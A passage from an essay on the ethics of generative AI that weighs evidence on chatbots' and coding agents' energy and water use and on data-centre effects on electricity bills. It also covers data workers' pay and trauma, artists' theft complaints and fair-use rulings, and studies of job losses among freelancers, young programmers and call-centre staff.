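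Together these replies defeat de Fine Licht's argument in its strict form. It is not absurd to say that a university has a pro tanto reason against buying computers. That reason supports using them for longer and choosing better suppliers, and the need to teach outweighs what remains of it. The same kind of reason could be decisive against a chatbot that a university barely needs. His argument still rules out treating any connection with a wrong as enough to forbid a tool, and critics who make an exception for their own computers can't then refuse the nurse an exception.

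## The evidence on energy, water and data workers

For years, AI companies published very little about how much electricity their chatbots use. Google was the first large provider to release measurements from its own data centres. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused 0.03 grams of carbon emissions. A 100-watt television uses that much electricity in about nine seconds.

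### What one message uses

Elsworth and colleagues measured the power used by the computers that run Gemini, added the data centres' overheads, such as cooling, and divided by the number of prompts. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh per prompt, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06 Wh. Machines kept idle in case of a surge and the overheads each added 0.02 Wh. Counting only busy AI chips, as many earlier tests did, would have given 0.10 Wh. Google's figure leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

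Google's emissions figure subtracts the clean power the company buys, which lowers the rate to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, although the grids that supply its data centres emitted 345 grams. At the grid rate, 0.24 Wh causes 0.083 grams of emissions. Making the hardware adds 0.01 grams, so the total is about three times what Google reported. The water figure includes only water that evaporates while cooling the data centre, not water that power stations use. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a reply of about a page, based on a life-cycle assessment it commissioned.

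Google reports the median because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest. The median describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give the total energy used. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 150 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 1.7 Wh.

Newer estimates for ordinary chats are similar. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026) puts the median at 0.31 Wh, and found that some well-known public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they did not account for how efficiently large data centres run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

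Someone who sends 20 such messages a day would do almost nothing for the climate by giving them up. At 0.6 Wh each, the messages use 12 Wh a day, or 0.04% of the 29,000 Wh that an average American household uses daily. At Google's rate, a year of these messages evaporates less than two litres of water, which is not enough to flush a toilet. Even with the higher emissions figure, they cause about 700 grams of emissions a year, roughly what a typical American car emits in under two miles.

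### What an agent uses

Agents are different because they call the model repeatedly, and each call includes most of what has happened so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, whose median request contained 68,000 word fragments, compared with about 1,000 in a chat. The system had already processed and stored about 93% of those fragments. Rereading stored text takes much less energy than processing it afresh, but the energy still adds up over hundreds of calls.

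The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy used by his own AI work in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026). Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which called the model more than 14,000 times. This used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 150 Wh per prompt, which is about 600 times as much as a median chat. The figure per prompt could be from 60 to 290 Wh, because Anthropic doesn't publish its energy use and he had to guess how much energy the model uses to reread earlier text.

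He is an unusually heavy user. He reports that his own median session used about 600 Wh, and that Simon Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) put the median at 41 Wh. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a study in which agents used 62 to 136 times as much energy per query as a single reply. The table converts some of these figures into hours of television by dividing the watt-hours by 100.

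| Use | Electricity | Time on a 100-watt television |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 9 seconds |
| Message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | 22 seconds |
| Couch's median coding session | 41 Wh | 25 minutes |
| Hausfather's average coding prompt | 150 Wh | 1½ hours |
| Hausfather's average day of coding | 3,000 Wh | 30 hours |

Researchers have not yet established these numbers. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored". *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) points out that an agent may hand parts of a job to other agents whose work doesn't fully show up in the main record, so a user's logs can understate what she used.

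At his current rate, Hausfather's AI use would take about 1,100 kWh of electricity a year, a tenth of what an average American household uses. With the average American power mix, that would produce about 370 kilograms of emissions, roughly half as much as a return flight from San Francisco to New York and 8% of a typical car's yearly emissions. If Anthropic's data centres use as much water per kilowatt-hour as Google's, his AI use also takes about 3.5 litres of water a day.

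These amounts are small beside the rest of an American's footprint, but someone who cares about the footprint of their flights has reason to care about them too. Whether they are justified depends largely on what the agent achieves. Hausfather contrasts using five agents on a hard research problem with using them to settle a bar bet. He also sends simple tasks to smaller models, which he estimates use a fifth to a seventh of the energy per word fragment. The user gets a worse result only if the smaller model can't do the job.

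### Training energy

The energy used to train a model has already been used by the time a new user arrives. Ostrovsky reports that the final training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Companies use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on final training.

Estimates of how training compares with use vary widely. Bray cites estimates that 80 to 90% of the energy goes into running models rather than training them. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the climate software company Watershed, attributes to training 32 to 56% of the AI emissions of an example firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. The share depends on how much the model is used before it is retired, which no leading developer discloses. To use invented figures, if training takes 100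 million kWh, it adds 1 Wh to each request when the model answers 100 billion requests, and 0.1 Wh when it answers a trillion.

Each extra request lowers the average training energy per request without adding to the total, but companies train new models because they expect people to use them. Developers could use less energy by training fewer and smaller models, though progress would be slower.

### Small figures and large totals

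The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used totals for data centres' electricity use. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2025. That was 17% more than in 2024 and slightly over 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

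Much of this electricity runs ordinary services such as video streaming and file storage. Data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA expects their use to more than triple to 465 TWh by 2030, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the total. Data centres are concentrated in the United States, where *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts their share of electricity at about 5% in 2025 and 9 to 17% by 2030. Ostrovsky puts AI alone at a few percent of American electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning.

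Ordinary chats can't account for much of the electricity that AI data centres use. If a billion people each sent ten prompts a day at 0.24 Wh, they would use about 0.9 TWh a year, less than 1% of the total. A million people running agents as heavily as Hausfather would use 1.1 TWh a year. The rest goes into training and experiments, longer reasoning, video, and AI systems that businesses run without anyone typing a prompt. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that if 10% of queries needed long reasoning, total energy use could more than double.

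Greater efficiency hasn't stopped the growth in electricity use. Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Yet *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the company's electricity use rose from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025. The previous year's rise was 27%, according to Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026). When AI becomes cheaper to run, people find more uses for it, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

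The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, around 2% of emissions from electricity worldwide. *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026) gives a far higher estimate, that AI already causes 1.2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 1.1% of its energy demand. That much energy would be at least 1,300 TWh, nearly three times the IEA's estimate for all data centres in 2025. Most of that energy must therefore fall outside data centres' electricity use, so the two estimates measure different things.

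For someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a recipe, the relevant figure is what that one request adds, which is tiny however large the total is. Governments and power companies have to plan for the total because they decide where data centres go, what fuel supplies them and who pays for the grid. A heavy user of agents, or a firm that buys them for thousands of employees, has reason to look at both figures.

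Most of the emissions from running models are avoidable. Hausfather estimates that largely clean power would cut the emissions from his own AI use by about 90%. The IEA says an advanced AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power station, so even building a nuclear plant to power one would add only 10–20% to its cost. The wait for clean power is a bigger drawback than the expense. xAI opened a data centre in 122 days by installing gas turbines, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* says that about 30% of planned American data centre capacity will use power generated on site, nearly three-quarters of it from gas.

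### Air, electricity bills and water

Averages don't show how a data centre affects the people who live near it. xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, reportedly without pollution controls. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, then rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods, according to a University of Tennessee analysis that Ostrovsky cites. Pollution controls or a grid connection would avoid most of this harm, so it is a good argument against powering data centres this way, but not against data centres in general.

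The effect on electricity bills is harder to establish. The strongest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid in a region from Illinois to the Atlantic coast. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in future years, and customers cover the cost through their bills. Writing for an Illinois consumer group, Sherman (2026) says in *Data centers and your electric bills* that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres, according to Howland (2026) in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*.

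These charges are only part of the cost of electricity. The monitor attributed 9% of PJM's total wholesale costs to data centres in the first part of 2026, when those costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Data centres therefore raise bills in the region, but they are not the main part of them.

But a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Ostrovsky also cites, found that American states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average prices, and that prices often rose less than the national average in states with many data centres, such as Virginia. New customers can share the cost of existing power stations and lines, but when there is no spare capacity, somebody has to pay for more. Some analysts blame PJM's forecasts rather than the electricity that data centres have actually used.

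A user who gives up her chatbot won't lower her neighbour's electricity bill, and Sherman says that even blocking a local data centre wouldn't, because the auctions cover many states. Rules about who pays could lower bills. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) describes a proposal under which, from June 2027, large new data centres would have to secure their own supply or accept power cuts when the grid is under strain. PJM would then stop buying reserve capacity for centres that don't secure their own supply. The plan needs federal approval, and much of it depends on the states. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its next auction until it removed data centres from the forecast.

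Water is also a local problem. Melbourne Business School says that proposed data centres in Australia's major cities would need as much water each day as 80,000 homes. Supporters reply that farms and even golf courses use more, but that doesn't help a city that is short of water. Companies can cool data centres with air instead, though this usually takes more electricity. Google says it will use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce. *Google's water stewardship commitments for local communities* (Koley and Townsend, 2026) announces plans for the company to replenish more water than it consumes.

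### What data workers do

Data work is part of making a model, and it recurs. Mawhorter (2025), in *Large Language Models and Labor*, points out that developers need more filtering whenever they train a new model or add newer information to an old one.

Some data work is dull and some is gruesome. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a system that writes autopsy reports, which requires people to sort and annotate thousands of items. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that underpaid Kenyans do the work behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots.

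The best-known pay figures come from January 2023, when Time magazine reported that Kenyan employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. These are not current rates, but Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya’s slums, they’re doing our digital dirty work*, found that workers in Nairobi were underpaid, and Koebler still described Kenyan workers as underpaid in March 2026.

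AI companies have begun to want more expert help, because as models improved, an ordinary reader could no longer tell which of two answers about tax law or chemistry was better. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators and planned to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. Specialists can usually get higher pay, so average pay may rise while the people who label disturbing images earn no more than before. Some generalists also lose the work altogether.

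### Psychological harm and the courts

The evidence of psychological harm comes mostly from people who moderated Facebook. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that a Kenyan doctor had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former moderators at Sama. They were suing Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, so their cases don't show how common the disorder is among all moderators, but there are too many of them to dismiss as a few unlucky people.

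More claims have followed. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes a suit against Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, seeking an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings per person. One worker accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who does not conform. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for their conditions. The dispute over moderators' mental health continued in November, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026).

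These remain allegations until a court rules on them. They also concern a social network, so it would be unfair to count all of this harm against chatbots. But the evidence is relevant because people who label violent material to train a chatbot's filters see much the same things and sometimes work for the same contractor. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, found moderators for ChatGPT uniting with those for Meta and TikTok.

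### What data workers ask for

Workers who have organised mostly ask for better terms, not an end to the work. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* describes how conditions at Sama led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023 and press for improvements. Kenya's Data Labelers Association has also taken up the complaints about low pay. In the Data Workers' Inquiry research project, 19 workers in six countries, including Venezuela, Syria and Germany, studied their own workplaces with colleagues. *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026), a Cairo Review essay on data workers around the world, likewise calls for workers to be protected and for companies to take responsibility for their wellbeing.

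People who join a union usually hope to keep their jobs, so this evidence may miss those who quit because they could no longer bear the work. Still, it is a reason not to assume that data workers want a boycott. A successful boycott would reduce demand for their labour without improving the terms for those who remained.

Mawhorter says fair pay is possible but would be "much more expensive". It might make labelling much more expensive, but it probably wouldn't raise the company's total spending by much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer relies on 10,000 people who each work 2,000 hours a year, and raises their pay from $2 to $10 an hour. The raise would cost $160 million a year. Anthropic's operating expenses, at their third-quarter 2026 rate, are about $70 billion a year, so a company of that size would spend about 0.2% more.

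The psychological harm is harder to remove with money. Companies can offer counselling, shorter shifts and the right to turn down the worst material, and they can have AI systems sort much of it first. But somebody may still have to check abusive material that the software has misjudged. Without those checks, some of it could reach users, which is why Mawhorter objects to exploiting the people who filter it and not to the filtering itself.

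## The evidence and arguments on creators' work and on jobs

Data workers earn little, but they are paid and know that they are helping to make a model. Nobody asked or paid most of the artists whose pictures were used to train image generators, and many of them call this theft. In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Goetze (2024) tries to support that accusation with an argument.

### What developers may have stolen

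Goetze first works out what the protesters mean by "art theft," which can mean several things. An open letter called image generators the greatest art heist in history, but unlike the victims of a heist, these artists still have their pictures. A generator can also copy a training picture almost exactly, though this is uncommon.

Imitating an artist's style comes closer to theft. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that they got better fantasy scenes by adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to their prompts. Rutkowski and others say interest in their commissioned work has fallen since then. But many users never ask for anyone's style, and beginners have always imitated artists they admire, so this complaint doesn't show that every use of a generator involves theft.

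That leaves labour. One artist compared AI developers to people who send robots into a farmer's field to harvest his wheat and deliver it to bakers. Goetze defends the comparison with an argument from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher:

1. Each person owns herself, so she owns her labour.
2. When she works on materials she has a right to use, she mixes her labour with them, and the product becomes hers.
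3. An artist works on things that are free to everyone, such as ideas, stories, techniques and very old pictures. The picture she makes is therefore hers.
4. Someone who takes her property without permission has no right to make anything from it. A thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain has done some work himself, but he still has no right to the cake.
5. Developers took billions of pictures without permission, so they had no right to build models from them.

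This is a moral argument, not a legal one. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone doesn't create a copyright.

Critics of Locke have long found the second step obscure. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours his tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted his juice. Goetze sets this problem aside. Other philosophers say that Locke treats property as a reward for the pains of labour, so his argument can't cover creative work, which is a pleasure. Goetze replies that long stretches of creative work are hard and unpleasant, and that people who enjoy physical work still own what they make.

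### Whether models learn as artists do

A defender of generative AI can argue that training a model on artists' pictures without permission isn't theft, because artists also learn from other people's pictures without asking. If that were theft, most art would be too. The defender can add that the artists whose pictures are used lose nothing they had.

Goetze answers that theft doesn't require a loss. It is wrong to copy a classmate's notes in secret even though he still has them, because he didn't agree to it. Artists don't need to ask permission to study each other's work, because they share it knowing that other artists will study it, and they generally welcome this. Until recently, few of them knew that anyone was collecting their pictures to train models. Goetze compares them to people who post personal details on Facebook for their friends and later learn that the company uses the details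 to target advertisements.

This is a good reply, but it means the argument depends mostly on something other than Locke's account of ownership. A carpenter who owns a chair can't stop visitors from studying it and learning to make chairs, so ownership alone doesn't determine which uses need permission. Goetze relies on accepted practice instead, and holds that people have to ask when no practice covers a use. But search engines also copied much of the web without asking, and hardly anyone called it theft, probably because the search engines sent readers to the sites they had copied. An image generator can take an artist's customers, so its developer could have guessed that many artists would refuse. The complaint about consent is therefore stronger for an illustrator's portfolio than for a forum post about fixing a tap.

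In June 2025, two American judges disagreed about whether training AI is comparable to human learning. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing books. Two days later Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected the comparison because no child can turn out countless competing works for anyone who asks. Chhabria has the better argument, which is much the same as Sloan's point about scale.

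Silk (2025), in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art*, defends the developers more narrowly, arguing that a model learns statistical patterns from its training pictures without completely reproducing them, and that a single picture has almost no effect on the result. Silk adds that the law lets artists borrow a style, as the video game Cuphead does from early Disney cartoons.

Because each picture has only a tiny effect, a developer owes each artist little, but it may still owe something to artists as a group. LAION-5B, a collection that developers have often used to train image generators, contains nearly 5 billion captioned pictures. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among them, it would pay about 20 cents per picture, or about $100 to an artist with 500 pictures in the collection.

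### Copying, not paying and competing

Silk thinks that people who accuse developers of stealing are often objecting to something else, which is free riding, or enjoying something without paying a share of it. A fare dodger on a half-empty bus is a free rider, but he does the other passengers almost no harm. Developers use artists' pictures without paying and then threaten the artists' living by offering a cheaper alternative.

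Bowman denies that infringing copyright is wrong in itself. He asks who suffers if he pirates every Fast and Furious film, and he thinks copyright does significant harm by giving one person a monopoly that lasts until 70 years after the author's death. That is a fair complaint about the length of copyright, but a working illustrator can object to what developers did without defending such a long term. Bowman also counts only harm as wrong. If a man secretly reads a friend's diary and never mentions it, most people would say he wronged her, even if she never suffers from it. Goetze's complaint about consent also concerns a wrong that doesn't depend on harm, so showing that nobody lost money wouldn't answer it.

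The word "theft" therefore covers three complaints: that developers copied people's work without consent, that they didn't pay, and that they now compete with the people they copied. The table shows three ways a developer could respond.

| Complaint | Developer buys a licence from each artist | Developer pays into a compulsory fund | Developer uses only very old work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying without consent | Cured | Not cured | Doesn't arise for living artists |
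| Not paying | Cured if the fee is fair | Cured if the fund is fair | Doesn't arise for living artists |
| Competing with the people copied | Not cured, though the fee makes up some lost income | Not cured, though the payment makes up some lost income | Competes with living artists but hasn't copied them |

A 2024 deal shows why a licence may not satisfy every creator. The publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company, reported to be Microsoft, train on their work for three years. Authors could refuse, and Daniel Kibblesmith, who had written a children's book, did. He said he would want enough money never to work again, because the technology's purpose was to put him out of work. HarperCollins had asked his permission and offered to pay him, so his remaining objection was to the competition.

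Goetze thinks royalties would fail for the same reason. Image generators work so fast and on such a scale that they are "suffocating the competition", and artists would keep losing opportunities even if developers paid to train on their work. An artist can't protect herself by refusing a licence either, because the developer can train on other artists' pictures and still take her customers. Union contracts may help more. The agreement Hollywood screenwriters won in 2023 bars studios from using AI-written text to reduce a writer's pay or credit, though it doesn't settle whether studios may train models on scripts.

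Licensing money also tends to go to companies that own large archives. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and a freelance illustrator has nothing comparable to sell. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, the Society, a group of legal scholars, warns that a hasty court decision could push Europe into a "licensing economy". It says multinational companies could then sell AI as a service while the problems of creators' consent and revenue sharing remained unsolved.

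### What the courts have decided

American law permits some copying without permission as *fair use*. Judges consider several factors, and in AI cases they have argued mostly about whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it damages the market for the original.

In the case against Anthropic, Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use. The company settled before a trial on the pirated copies.

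A different judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against the settlement.

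The settlement answers the moral complaints less fully than its size suggests, because it compensates authors for piracy, not for training. If Anthropic bought a second-hand copy of a novel and scanned it, the novelist gets nothing, and the company didn't need her permission. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to retrain its models. The $1.5 billion settlement equals about eight days of the company's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

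Chhabria ruled for Meta only because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. He thought better-prepared authors would often win. He took the complaint about competition seriously, while Alsup thought copyright law didn't cover it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both judges ruled only on the facts before them.

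On 29 September 2026, an American appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments. ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos whose questions drew on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries that the legal publisher Thomson Reuters adds to judgments. The court held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with the publisher and used its material for much the same purpose.

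The ruling may not apply to chatbots. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) notes that ROSS's system wasn't generative, that headnotes are less creative than novels, and that ROSS competed with the publisher more directly than a chatbot competes with an author. Some authors also dislike the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied the rule that nobody can own a sentence whose idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

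The next important decision may come from New York, where a judge is considering a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. In a brief to that court, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that developers can already buy licences, so taking work without a licence damages a real market. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that training is fair use. Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that American courts had not settled the question by early November.

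In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim because the model does not store copies of Getty's pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's appeal, which reached the Court of Appeal a year later. Because Getty dropped the training claim, the appeal can't settle whether a developer may train on copyrighted pictures in Britain. A week after the High Court's judgment, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

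The European Union's highest court is considering its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, in which a Hungarian news publisher objects to Google's Gemini using its articles to answer questions. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) gave the court his opinion, which doesn't bind the judges, on 3 November 2026. He thinks training a model involves copying, but European law makes an exception for automated analysis of text and data, from which owners can opt out. He finds that applying this exception to training wouldn't unreasonably harm copyright owners. He treats fetching an article to answer a user separately, and Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that in his view this may breach copyright rules.

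This affects users too, because each time someone asks a chatbot about today's news, it may copy an article again so they don't need to visit the newspaper's website.

### Why legality does not settle the matter

Even if courts everywhere declared training lawful, artists could still complain that developers should have asked them. Lying to a friend is usually legal, but it can still be wrong. A ruling against the developers would not prove that they had wronged anyone morally either, since Bowman could reply that the law is bad.

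The law also varies in ways that morality presumably doesn't. Getty's claim about training failed because of where the computers were, which made no difference to the photographers. Anthropic's duty to an author depended on whether it had bought one copy of her book, a purchase that might have earned her a dollar or two in royalties. Judges also answer a narrower question than the moral one. Szpunar himself writes that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of the implications of AI.

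But the law has some moral weight. Authors and publishers make plans that depend on copyright, and a company that secretly breaks rules it expects others to follow treats them unfairly. That is a reason to judge training on pirated books more harshly than training on bought ones, even though the authors consented to neither.

### What has happened to jobs

The clearest evidence on whether models take creators' customers concerns freelancers. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied more than a million job advertisements on a large freelancing website from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared writing and programming jobs with jobs that ChatGPT could not easily do, such as audio and video work. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and programming fell 21% relative to the others, and writing fell most. After image generators appeared,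 advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17%.

A general slump probably doesn't explain the results, because it would have reduced the other jobs too. But the study covers one website and an early period, and it counts advertisements, not incomes. An illustrator with regular clients may never have used the site.

Machine translation was already slowing the growth of translators' jobs before ChatGPT. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared American regions where people took up Google Translate to different degrees. Where use rose by one percentage point more, translators' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translating jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show how much chatbots have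 added to the effect.

In a University of Cambridge survey reported by Clementine Collett in 2025, 39% of 258 published British novelists said that generative AI had already reduced their income. Novelists who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and an author can't easily tell why a publisher didn't offer work. Many novelists also earn part of their living from copywriting and other commercial work, which a chatbot can replace more easily than a novel.

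Programmers' prospects seem to depend on age. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. The pattern was similar in customer service. Across all occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to less exposed jobs, even when the researchers compared people within the same firm. But these falls may partly reflect technology companies' unusually heavy hiring during the pandemic and the rise in interest rates at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Comparing people within a firm removes only some of these influences, since a firm short of money may stop hiring young programmers before it stops hiring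 anyone else.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, programmers and customer support staff, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots earned and worked about as much as those who didn't, and the researchers could rule out average effects above 2%. This is strong evidence that chatbots hadn't yet changed much for people in ordinary jobs. It is weaker evidence about graduates whom nobody hired, or about freelance illustrators, whose occupation wasn't in the study.

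*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, estimates that the number of call-centre workers worldwide has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries, at about the time companies began using AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually at lower pay. The timing is consistent with chatbots causing the decline, but Revelio had no comparison group to prove it. Its figures also come largely from online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers may not have.

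Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The count could be too high because, as Bowman points out, chief executives may blame AI to make layoffs more acceptable or to persuade shareholders that an investment has paid off. It could also be too low because it leaves out freelancers who lose work and posts that companies never fill. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, but few graphic designers can quickly retrain as electricians.

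The studies suggest that some freelance writers and designers have lost a good deal of work because of generative AI, and that it has probably made it harder for young programmers to start a career. They don't show large losses across the workforce, at least through the dates they cover. Bowman doubted that training had caused economic harm to book publishers. He may be right about publishers, but the people whose work trained the models include many of the freelancers who have lost commissions.

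### Whether replacing workers wrongs them

Harming someone means making her worse off, while wronging her means denying her something she has a claim to. If a better baker opens across the street, the old baker may lose half her customers. The newcomer has harmed her but hasn't wronged her, because the customers were free to go elsewhere.

Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to fill in a tax return with software, move crates with a forklift truck or ride in a lift without an operator, even though a person could be paid to do the work in each case. So anyone who objects to using an AI picture on a poster needs to say what makes it different.

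Goetze argues that art is special because earlier machines took over dull, dirty and dangerous tasks, while image generators threaten an activity that makes life worth living. But the generators threaten the income of people who draw for a living, not anyone's ability to draw, and a call-centre worker in Manila needs her wages as much as an illustrator does. Silk adds that even if fewer people make a living as artists, more people may make art for themselves. That is some consolation for the public, but not for illustrators who have to take other jobs and draw in their spare time.

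A better answer is that the developers built the replacement out of the work of the people it replaces. Early factory owners did something similar when they studied how skilled craftsmen worked, divided the job into simple steps and hired people at lower wages to do them. But the craftsmen earned wages while their employers watched them, and experts who helped design tax software normally knew what they were helping to build. Developers who used an illustrator's portfolio to build a generator neither paid nor warned the illustrator.

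Some call-centre staff fall between the two. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an assistant that learned from customer support conversations and suggested replies for agents to use. The most skilled agents, whose conversations taught it the most, gained the least from using it. They had agreed to do their jobs for a salary, but probably not to train a system that made their skill less valuable.

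Losing work to a machine therefore harms a worker but does not by itself wrong her. It becomes part of a wrong when the developer built the machine using her work without her consent. Paying the illustrator afterwards would make up for some of the wrong, but she would still have fewer clients, as she would if the developer had trained the generator only on very old paintings. Governments can soften that harm with retraining and unemployment pay, as they can for anyone who loses a job.

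Responsibility for a lost job also lies mostly with whoever decided to cut it. Bowman says that one person's use of a model probably puts nobody out of work, and for many uses this is clearly true. A father who generates a dragon for his daughter's birthday card would never have hired an illustrator. But a publisher that replaces its regular cover artist with a model takes income from a particular person, and the model may have been trained on her covers. The publisher therefore has a much stronger reason than the father to pay a human.

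## The evidence on the good the tools do

A clinic with too few doctors has a better reason to use a language model than a publisher that wants a cheaper cover, provided the model helps patients. A randomised trial can show whether it does by comparing people randomly chosen to get the tool with people who don't get it. The trials of 2025 and 2026 mostly found smaller benefits than users expect.

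How far a benefit justifies using generative AI also depends on who gets the benefit, whether something cheaper or less harmful would have provided it, and whether achieving it requires hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

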